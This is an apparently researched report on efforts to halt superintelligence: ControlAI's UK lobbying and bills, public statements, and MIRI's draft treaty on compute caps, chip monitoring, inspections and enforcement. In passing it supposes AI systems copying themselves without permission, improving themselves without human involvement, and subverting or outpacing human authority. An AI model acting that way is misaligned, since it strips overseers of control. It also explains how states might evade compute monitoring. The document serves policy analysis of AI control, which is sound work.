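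ControlAI's signature count has grown more slowly over time, although García Martínez also wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". ControlAI passed 100 signatures in December 2025, about a year after it started, which is roughly eight a month. It took another five months to reach 125, or five a month, and in August it was still reporting "125+". The message may have spread faster in speeches and questions to ministers, which she also mentions, while ControlAI ran out of legislators who were easy to convince.

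By then it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries.

| Country | Briefings | Lawmakers who publicly support the campaign | Staff on this work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Over 150 parliamentarians, and the Prime Minister's office | 125+ | About 3 |
| Canada | About 100 lawmakers | 30+ | 1 |
| United States | 18 members of Congress; staff at over 90 congressional offices | None published | About 1.2 |
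| Germany | No separate figure | None published | 1 |

ControlAI advertises briefings for over 100 "members of Congress and staff", but lgonza counted only 18 members among them in May. Canada looks more promising. One employee met about 100 lawmakers there in nine months, and Miotti, Leahy and Max Tegmark testified at a series of hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament.

In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea (2026; Miotti, posting under his first name) says ControlAI has fewer than 15 staff in total. He calls its budget small compared with the scale of the problem but gives no figure. ControlAI has published a much more ambitious plan to spend $50 million a year for what it considers a 10% chance of a ban.

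### What the legislators signed

When ControlAI showed its draft statement to several members of Parliament (MPs) and their staff, they all said nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. ControlAI kept the word, and they turned out to be wrong. This is good evidence for ControlAI's complaint that cautious policy experts underestimate politicians.

But the wording made signing easier. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* opens by saying that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have stated that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". A legislator can accept that they said this without agreeing with it. The statement then praises specialised AI for its benefits to science and medicine, and makes its boldest claim, that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." It ends with a call for Britain to manage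 the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

The text falls well short of a ban. It doesn't mention a prohibition or a pause, and binding regulation could mean safety tests before release, or even the slower pace of development that Miotti thinks is useless. Labour had already promised AI legislation, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy.

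Some supporters want less than ControlAI does. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads the campaign there. In July 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that she defined success as serious investment in Britain's own AI, and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, "with guardrails put in place". She may also favour a ban, but these goals don't require one.

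ControlAI chose the mild wording as a first step. García Martínez says that once legislators understood the problem, her team could talk to them about a prohibition. This seems to have worked with many of them. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and members of the Lords, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, asking him to back a ban on superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) names five of the signatories, four of whom are on ControlAI's list of supporters. About 93 members of the two Houses had signed the original statement by May. If everyone who signed the letter came from that group, about three-quarters of the group had moved on to supporting a ban. The real share is probably lower, because the letter was also open to others.

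### Does a signature lead to a law?

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has gone further than any other supporter. In March 2026 he proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill, drafted with ControlAI's advice, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven other MPs sponsored the amendment. About 46 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement by May, so at least 34 of them did not sponsor it, though MPs can vote for an amendment without sponsoring it.

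Tim Clement-Jones, another supporter, later proposed a similar power in the Lords. The government rejected the idea of a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers an AI that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Defining superintelligence by what it could do to the state avoids the trouble that Sanders and Casar had in comparing machines with people, and ordinary products would not fall under the definition. But nobody can safely test whether an AI could overpower a government. In practice, the important part of the bill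 would be the government's power to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could help someone build such a system.

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives an ordinary MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without the government's help, and MPs often use them just to draw attention to a subject. The government said Sobel's bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November, but according to Mondaq it was unlikely to get much further.

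Supporters have also started debates in Parliament. The Lords held two in January 2026 that touched on superintelligence, one of them about an international moratorium. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP who signed the statement, arranged to lead one in the Commons. It was announced for the evening of 26 October (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*) but was still to come on 18 November (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*), so it had probably been postponed.

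A signature therefore seems to predict some further action, at least from the keenest supporters. A few MPs can propose an amendment, introduce a bill or hold a debate by themselves, but passing a law takes a majority, and 46 MPs are 7% of the House of Commons. Nobody knows how the others would vote if their party leaders told them to oppose a ban.

### Legislators first, or voters first?

Da Rui and Fournes, of PauseAI, doubt that legislators ControlAI has convinced will act without pressure from voters. They add that unless a visible movement holds politicians to their position, lobbyists can easily win back those who agree only in private.

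ControlAI replies that most legislators have never heard of the danger, and voters' letters would mean little to them until somebody explained it. Miotti thinks that countries will have to spend money and give up diplomatic influence to prevent superintelligence, and that no government will do this unless the people in charge really understand why. García Martínez adds that a British legislator has between two and five staff and no time to look for research papers, so somebody has to go and tell them about the danger.

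British experience is a partial answer to PauseAI. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails to politicians, but lgonza estimates that these alone produced only five to ten of the 125 signatures. Legislators signed, and some then did a good deal more, without a mass movement behind them. The objection also hardly applies to the Lords, who make up about half of ControlAI's supporters at Westminster, because they never face an election. (They also have less power. The Lords can delay most bills but not block them for good.)

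A politician risks very little by signing, however. Da Rui and Fournes are talking about opposing a powerful industry, and their objection is more convincing there. The government rejected both the shutdown power and the ban, and the supporters had no obvious way to punish it.

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it is among the fastest and cheapest at winning over legislators. lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and has some of its staff among the founders, and the post openly admits this conflict of interest. The figures are useful anyway, and they are rather kinder to PauseAI than lgonza's conclusion is.

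| Campaign | Legislators' support | Time taken | Main method | Change in the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 in four legislatures | 16 months | Briefings | None so far |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and Lords | About 5½ years | Pressure from constituents | None listed |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the European Union | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Public pressure and local referendums | Contributed to the referendum |
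| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3½ years | Mass letter-writing and a coalition of charities | Climate Change Act 2008 |

The People's Pledge and the Big Ask both relied on large numbers of voters and helped to change the law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began. But both campaigns started with advantages that ControlAI lacks. Polls showed 61% of the public in favour of a European referendum before the People's Pledge existed, and most people accepted by 2005 that the climate was changing. Zero Hour also mobilised constituents, but its campaign has not led to a law. Four campaigns are too few to establish whether mobilising constituents works, particularly when lgonza picked the comparisons from well-known and fairly successful ones.

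A campaign can also lose much of its support at an election. The Conservative Environment Network, another of the eight, had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the Conservatives lost in 2024. ControlAI recruits from every party, so a change of government should do it less harm.

In practice, the two organisations are growing more alike. PauseAI briefs some politicians itself, and ControlAI has built tools that over 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used to send more than 160,000 messages by January 2026. ControlAI now counts more than 195,000 messages in the United States alone. If all of these had gone to Congress, each of its 535 members would have received about 365, compared with about eleven per House member from PauseAI US's volunteers. Yet ControlAI has published no list of American supporters, so a large volume of email evidently doesn't produce legislators'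 signatures by itself. American legislators may have more to lose by signing.

### Statements by prominent people

The scientists and company heads in the first line of ControlAI's statement had signed their own declaration, the one-sentence 2023 warning about extinction. Campaigners can cite such declarations when they brief politicians. The declarations also make it less embarrassing for a politician to agree, since it is harder to call the fear eccentric when Nobel laureates share it.

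In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a stronger statement, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Both conditions would have to be met, so superintelligence would remain illegal as long as the public didn't want it, even if every scientist were satisfied. The text does not specify who would decide that either condition had been met, or how. A government that opposed the ban could therefore lift it early by declaring a consensus on little evidence, while a supportive government could keep it indefinitely by citing a few dissenting scientists.

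The petition's organisers plainly wanted a variety of signatories. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported that hundreds of public figures had signed at the launch, including Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon. Miotti also names Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Republicans and Democrats can each find someone respectable on the list, which should help in Congress, where a cause identified with one party usually loses the other's support.

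Members of the public could sign too. The latest total, from April 2026, is more than 136,000, according to *Cheat Sheet*, a volunteer's notes for people about to meet a legislator. That is over four times as many as signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but it is still small for a worldwide petition, and signing a web form shows even less commitment than writing to an MP.

A month before the superintelligence statement, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The French AI safety organisation CeSIA and its fellow organisers launched it during the United Nations General Assembly. The signatories ask governments to agree internationally, by the end of 2026, on things AI must never do. The organisers suggested possible red lines, such as giving an AI authority to launch nuclear weapons or letting it copy itself without permission,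 but left the choice to governments.

The two demands would affect companies differently. Under the Future of Life Institute's prohibition, a company could not develop superintelligence, however well it behaved. Under most red lines, a company could go on training larger models as long as the models did not do anything forbidden. Governments would find red lines easier to accept because they could start with uses of AI that hardly anyone defends. A strict red line might still stop some development, for example if companies had to prove before training that a model could not copy itself and were unable to do so. Unlike the superintelligence statement, the red lines call has a deadline, so its supporters can tell whether governments have met it.

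Neither list has any power over a government, as the Future of Life Institute had already learned from its 2023 letter. Since then, campaigners have probably gained more from citing famous names in the briefings than from any direct pressure those names put on governments.

### Lobbying and campaign money on the other side

ControlAI mostly meets ordinary members of Parliament, while AI companies meet ministers. Using official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry had nearly nine times as many meetings as all non-industry groups combined. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind alone had 37 there, while those groups had 28.

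These figures don't prove that companies wrote the government's policy. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies that might invest in Britain, and many of the meetings may have had nothing to do with a ban. But ministers decide which bills get enough parliamentary time to pass, so ControlAI could double its support among ordinary MPs and still fail if it never persuades ministers.

In the United States, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to figures that García Martínez quotes from another advocate. ControlAI had the equivalent of about 1.2 people meeting congressional offices. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Amazon's 126 lobbyists also work on issues like taxes and deliveries.

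American companies can also spend money on elections. Before the November 2026 congressional elections, technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million through two new *super PACs*, according to García Martínez. These are political funds that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. They were targeting politicians who seemed not supportive enough of AI, a method the cryptocurrency industry had used before. Spread over 50 contests, $200 million would pay for $4 million of advertising in each. The funds don't need to defeat many politicians, because a member of Congress who has seen a colleague lose a seat this way may decide to stay quiet about superintelligence, even after a good briefing from ControlAI.

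This makes PauseAI's argument stronger in Washington than in London. Campaigners for a halt will not match the industry's money, so they would have to offer politicians votes. But the money did not stop Sanders and Casar from introducing their bill two months before the elections, when the funds were ready to spend.

### What changed the prime minister's mind?

In September 2026 Burnham's government refused to support Sobel's ban. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was at a "tipping point" and that AI might soon improve itself without human involvement. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

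He had been asked in the September letter to use that presidency to seek an international agreement, and ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office. It is unclear whether the campaign worked, because The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* collects press comment that points to other causes. One commentator thought it had taken a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the AI Security Institute to get Burnham "truly exercised". Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. The institute told him in its letter that AI might advance faster than anyone's ability to control it.

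If that is right, the most effective people on the inside were government scientists, who did not need to seek meetings with MPs. ControlAI's briefings may have made the scientists' warning sound more familiar, but nobody outside Downing Street can tell how much this mattered.

Burnham's proposal is also much weaker than a ban. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about the risks, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve good purposes. A company could promise all of this and still try to build superintelligence. If governments took the first aim literally, they would have to forbid any system that people could not control, which is most of what ControlAI wants. That agreement would come almost a year after the deadline in the red lines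 call. It would also need the support of the United States, whose president wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

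## What would an enforceable halt require?

If Britain and the United States banned superintelligence, they would want proof that China had stopped working on it too, and China would want the same proof about them. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as stopping, who inspects the data centres, and what happens to a country that refuses. MIRI has tried to answer these questions by drafting an international agreement.

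### How MIRI turned to politics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, came to doubt that technical research, at MIRI or elsewhere, would show how to control superhuman AI in time. A week after the 2023 open letter, he wrote in TIME that he hadn't signed it because it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with an airstrike. MIRI began moving towards policy and public argument in mid-2023, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025).

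In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), they offer far less argument for their claims that a treaty is the best remedy and that governments need one now.

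Two months after the book, MIRI published its draft agreement, which it defends on less extreme assumptions than the book's. MIRI argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries already guard against dangers hundreds of times less likely.

### The limits on training

In Article I of the fifteen-article draft, members promise not to build superintelligence, to prevent anyone in their territory from building it, and not to obstruct reasonable measures against countries that don't join. MIRI modelled this promise on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, but made it stricter because MIRI doesn't expect the world to survive even one illegal superintelligence. The world has so far survived India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquiring nuclear weapons despite the treaty.

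Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, but inspectors wouldn't need to, because the agreement presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would mostly measure compute. The Sanders and Casar bill requires deciding whether a machine exceeds people in most domains, which is harder.

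Article III makes the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council, and either can veto any decision. A technical body does the daily work. In an emergency its director can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

Article IV sets the limits on training.

| Training run | Status under the agreement |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free, with no need to report it |
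| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Legal with advance approval, using only techniques on an official list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

MIRI would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The cap is low even for 2025, when between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using these models, partly because developers have published many of them and no government could recall every copy. The last limit in the table would stop companies from greatly improving an old model instead of training a new one.

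A developer who wants to train a medium-sized model must show inspectors all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, must then approve the run in writing. A Chinese inspector could therefore block an American university's project, and an American inspector could do the same in China.

### Finding and watching the chips

Article V covers existing chips. MIRI measures them against the H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. Within 120 days, every linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government has declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Owners would keep their chips and could continue running existing models. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and even broken ones would count until inspectors certified their destruction.

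Article VI extends the monitoring to chip factories. MIRI thinks this is practical because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and countries outside the agreement would generally be unable to buy any.

Under Article VII, inspectors would check what the chips are doing. Running a finished model (*inference*) would remain legal. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so connecting them with slow cables would prevent training but still allow inference. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure electricity use, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

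### How long would an illegal training run take?

The compute used in a training run equals the number of chips, times the operations each chip can perform per second, times utilisation (the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice), times the length of the run. At the low numerical precision MIRI assumes, an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. With 50% utilisation, the largest unregistered cluster performs:

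16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

It would need about two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴. It would pass 10²² after a week, and the run would be illegal from then on without approval. A country that hid more chips would need much less time.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | When MIRI expects governments to have registered it |
|---|---|---|---|
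| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The last column conflicts with Article V, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100s. By MIRI's timetable, they would probably miss that deadline for the smallest clusters. The delay matters little at first because those clusters are so slow.

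If researchers found algorithms that needed only a tenth of the compute for the same result, sixteen chips would still take two years to reach the cap, but a model trained at the cap would be as good as one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the cap, but a developer could then legally train a better model. The sixteen chips could match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today in 73 days, and DeepSeek-R1 in less than ten months.

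MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year. At that rate, governments would have to lower the cap to 10²³ FLOP and the limit on unregistered clusters to 1.6 H100 chips after slightly over two years to restore the original protection. After three years the limit on clusters would have to be about 0.6 of an H100, and eventually governments would have to monitor home computers. MIRI considers such monitoring morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so it wants to restrict the research behind these gains instead.

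### Researchers, inspections and punishment

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, help people train models outside monitored data centres, or improve AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal. Members may not fund, teach or publish the research that the technical body prohibits. Article IX requires each country to set up an agency to warn and punish researchers. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, track their employment, and place auditors in some organisations.

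Under Article X, countries share intelligence and offer asylum to whistleblowers. A member can also ask for a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council has to approve every inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. This is a serious weakness, because those two countries are the best equipped to cheat. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a suspected country has no right to refuse an inspection, although no government has yet used its power to demand one, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). MIRI also relies on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to watch each other.

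Article XI gives a country accused of cheating 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. Article XII allows members to sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment as a last resort.

The remaining articles cover changes to the agreement. The technical body can test permitted models to see whether the limits are still low enough (Article XIII), and the council can amend the text (Article XIV). Under Article XV, the agreement has no expiry date. A country may leave after 12 months' notice, but it must first give up its large chip clusters and the equipment for making advanced chips, and other countries may still attack any project it starts later. These terms seem severe enough to discourage countries from leaving, though they might also discourage them from joining.

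### An off switch for governments that are not ready to halt

Barnett and Scher use the term *off switch* for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let governments halt dangerous AI development whenever they decided to. A government could help build it without agreeing that a halt is necessary now. It would also help against terrorists who misuse AI.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that governments may need the capacity to restrict training, inference, and *post-training*, which means further training of a finished model. If nobody has built a dangerous model yet, stopping large training runs may be enough. Once one exists, governments also have to control who runs it and who modifies it.

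MIRI's agreement focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models didn't seem able to do much AI research by themselves. That assumption is weaker now, and Scher thinks AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A halt would then have to cover the work existing models do, and MIRI admits it is unclear how hard that would be to monitor.

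Barnett and colleagues list 35 measures that could provide the three capacities. They rate 15 as technically ready, including inspecting data centres, protecting whistleblowers and tracking key researchers. Another eight lack a working prototype or a clear definition. These include controls inside chips that would let inspectors check remotely where a chip is and what it is doing. MIRI expects secure versions of these controls to take two to five years to develop, so a halt that began sooner would need inspectors inside data centres.

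Governments could avoid some of this work by closing the chip factories, which Barnett and colleagues call a *chip production moratorium*. Rival countries can tell from satellite images and electricity use whether a factory is running, which is much easier than checking what a computer is calculating. But existing chips would keep working, so a moratorium would do less good the longer governments waited. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years.

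MIRI also sketches a six-stage path. The United States and China would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. Next, they would exchange the locations of data centres and warn each other of large training runs, then negotiate limits and test ways to check them. The full agreement would come only in the fourth stage. In the last two, researchers would solve the safety problems and the world would build superintelligence carefully. MIRI therefore wants a very long pause rather than a permanent ban, despite the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

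### Rival plans and how they would end

Barnett and colleagues summarise two other proposals for a halt: *A Narrow Path*, the ControlAI plan that Miotti helped to write, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a third, *AI 2040*. In its scenario, called Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, to 2040. The group recommends this plan but doesn't predict that it will happen.

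| Plan | Cap | Duration | Enforcer | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model | Unlimited; perhaps decades | Member states, led by the United States and China | Reliable methods for controlling superintelligence, and safeguards against misuse |
| *A Narrow Path* | Licences above set levels of compute; bans on capabilities such as self-improvement | Two decades | National regulators, then a treaty | The end of the two decades |
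| *Keep the Future Human* | Limits on the compute used to create AI systems | No planned end | Controls built into chips; legal liability for developers | None |
| Plan A | The ability of top human experts, from 2035 | Five years | Each country regulates its own companies while the others check | Restart in 2040 |

The duration and exit entries for Aguirre's plan follow Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke infers them from Aguirre's position that people should never develop certain kinds of AI.

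Plan A and MIRI's agreement differ on how far AI may safely advance before the pause. MIRI wants to stop before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research. Plan A pauses only when AI matches the best human experts, which would give people more of AI's benefits and more help with safety research. MIRI replies that early systems of this kind could help with safety only if people could already trust or control them. It thinks a five-year pause might greatly reduce the danger but might also be too short.

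Finke compared nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties and found that none sets out specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. A fixed term is the easiest condition to check, but companies could spend its last years preparing to race as soon as it expires. MIRI's condition addresses the danger more directly, since it requires an established consensus that the safety methods work. But governments would argue about whether such a consensus existed, and companies would have billions of dollars at stake.

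Finke recommends starting with a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for going further. Governments could then raise the compute limit in steps, which would also reduce overhang. This seems more realistic than asking governments to agree beforehand on how the halt would end, but it means they would sign without knowing the conditions for ending it.

### Would the United States and China sign?

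According to MIRI, neither government was worried enough to sign the agreement in 2025. When MIRI formally published it in July 2026, MIRI wrote that the political will still did not exist. A month earlier, the historian Niall Ferguson had seen "little sign" of an arms control agreement on AI between the two governments (Ferguson (2026)). The governments have since agreed to hold talks about superintelligence, but neither has offered to stop building it.

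The United States would have to give up its lead, which Finke puts at about seven months. MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without forcing others to follow, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. A halt that lasts for decades would therefore require both countries to stop and a way to keep everyone else from catching up.

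MIRI thinks that leaders who understood the danger would sign, because superintelligence would kill the winner of the race too. Finke draws a parallel with the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that it would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher, and governments in that period accepted international inspections they might otherwise have found intolerable. But everyone had seen what a nuclear bomb does. A leader who thinks his own scientists could control a superintelligence will still see an enormous benefit in building one.

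Even two frightened governments might find a pause hard to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has fewer and fewer new ideas left to copy. The leader can use that time to discover the cheating and restart development. The pause holds as long as neither country has to spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating.

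In Gan's example, both countries keep adding computers during the pause, and total compute doubles every six months, so a country that starts cheating later can work faster. After two years, the country that is behind would need only 5.7 months to catch up. Each country must therefore watch the other more closely as the pause goes on, and after 18.9 months the pause is no longer worth the cost. The pause would last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but if monitoring cost twice as much, they would have no reason to begin.

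Gan took many of these numbers from an invented scenario, so they don't predict when a real agreement would fail. But the mechanism is still a problem for long pauses such as Plan A's, which would last 60 months, and MIRI's, which might last decades. Article VI of MIRI's draft lets the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. If Gan's argument holds, the council would have to use this power, and MIRI should probably have made the limit compulsory.

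China might also sign in bad faith. The AI Futures Project thinks a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of success under Plan A and would not be worth attempting. A reader of its blog objected that China could gain just by slowing the United States down, even if the secret project failed. This is plausible if China expects to escape punishment. But if the United States discovered the project, it would resume development with most of its lead intact.

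### Could a country cheat without anyone noticing?

MIRI thinks intelligence agencies can probably find any data centre with 10,000 H100s or more. The chips alone would draw about seven megawatts, and the building would need conspicuous power lines and cooling. MIRI is unsure whether agencies could find sites with 1,000 chips, and expects those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. By the formula above, 1,000 hidden chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, nearly eight times as many as were used to train DeepSeek-R1. That is unlikely to produce a superintelligence with present methods, but it is far above the cap.

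The chips for a secret project may already be in place. MIRI estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Inspectors would have to trace them through sales records, interviews and informers. Supporters of Plan A are less worried. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, they say that about 99% of the compute useful for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. This is reassuring while the open projects continue, but less so during a halt, when even a slow secret project could overtake everyone.

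A cheat could also link many small clusters over the internet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a training run split among 20 sites and suggests that a government determined to cheat could easily afford 30% in extra costs. With that overhead, twenty clusters of 16 H100s would reach MIRI's cap in about seven weeks, instead of the two years a single cluster would need. The draft prohibits this, but inspectors would have to find twenty clusters that could each fit in an ordinary room.

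Some sceptics conclude that compute controls will work only for a limited time. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors could lose the ability to spot large training runs within a decade if training keeps spreading out. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) counters that spreading the work out doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, so whoever owns the most will stay ahead. Both could be right, since the largest companies might keep their lead while small groups also became dangerous. A halt has to stop the small groups too, which is a good argument for tracking chips soon.

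Research is even easier to hide. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new algorithms behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. MIRI would leave clusters twice that size unregistered. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret researcher would eventually need more chips to find out which ideas are useful.

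The law would also deter most people from frontier research. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold gain in efficiency would take at least 21 years instead of two. Progress might slow less, because the remaining researchers could start with the easiest ideas. A single discovery can also weaken a halt considerably. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current chatbots, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

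### Surveillance and power

Scher lists 28 ways to enforce a ban on research, many of which involve watching people. Governments could put monitoring software on researchers' work computers, question them with lie detectors, or run sting operations that offer them illegal jobs. He warns that some of these ideas may prove undesirable. Other methods are already used in other industries. American regulators keep full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and the country's financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects.

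MIRI defends restricting research mainly on the grounds that it would affect few people. It estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable figure for everyone who matters to frontier research. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international programme did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. But more people could do the restricted research if algorithms needed less computing power, since tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI. An American court might also refuse to let the government suppress research. Courts have never fully tested whether the right to free speech permits the law that makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it.

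The agreement would also concentrate power in two governments. The council could amend the text without asking the other members, so a country such as Brazil or France might have to obey rules it had no vote on. MIRI says the council could admit more countries, and expects powerful states to bargain for a seat on it before joining the agreement.

MIRI answers that the present course is far more likely to end in tyranny, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. Barnett and Scher, who both work at MIRI, had been less certain six months earlier. They rated the risk of a lasting bad outcome, such as a permanent dictatorship, as medium both under a halt and in a world where governments mostly leave AI companies alone. A halt would give people time to choose who should control the technology, but it would also give two governments new powers over computing that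 they might not want to give back.

### Would enforcement lead to war?

Article XII would let a government attack a foreign data centre if it had credible evidence of an illegal project. The government should normally try sanctions first, and it must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop. It may not seize territory or overthrow the other government. Members promise not to retaliate against attacks that follow these rules.

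MIRI argues that countries already defend themselves in this way, and that stating the threat openly makes it more likely to deter. It cites the computer virus that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The examples suggest that powerful countries could stop a weaker one from building superintelligence, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if the United States bombed a data centre in China. A country outside the agreement also will not have promised to hold back.

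Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under an agreed halt and high if countries instead rely on threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects. Inspections and a complaints procedure make a mistaken attack less likely, but if they failed, Article XII would leave governments making much the same threats. Between the two superpowers, the more believable punishment is the one in Gan's model, where the country that discovers the cheating resumes its own development.

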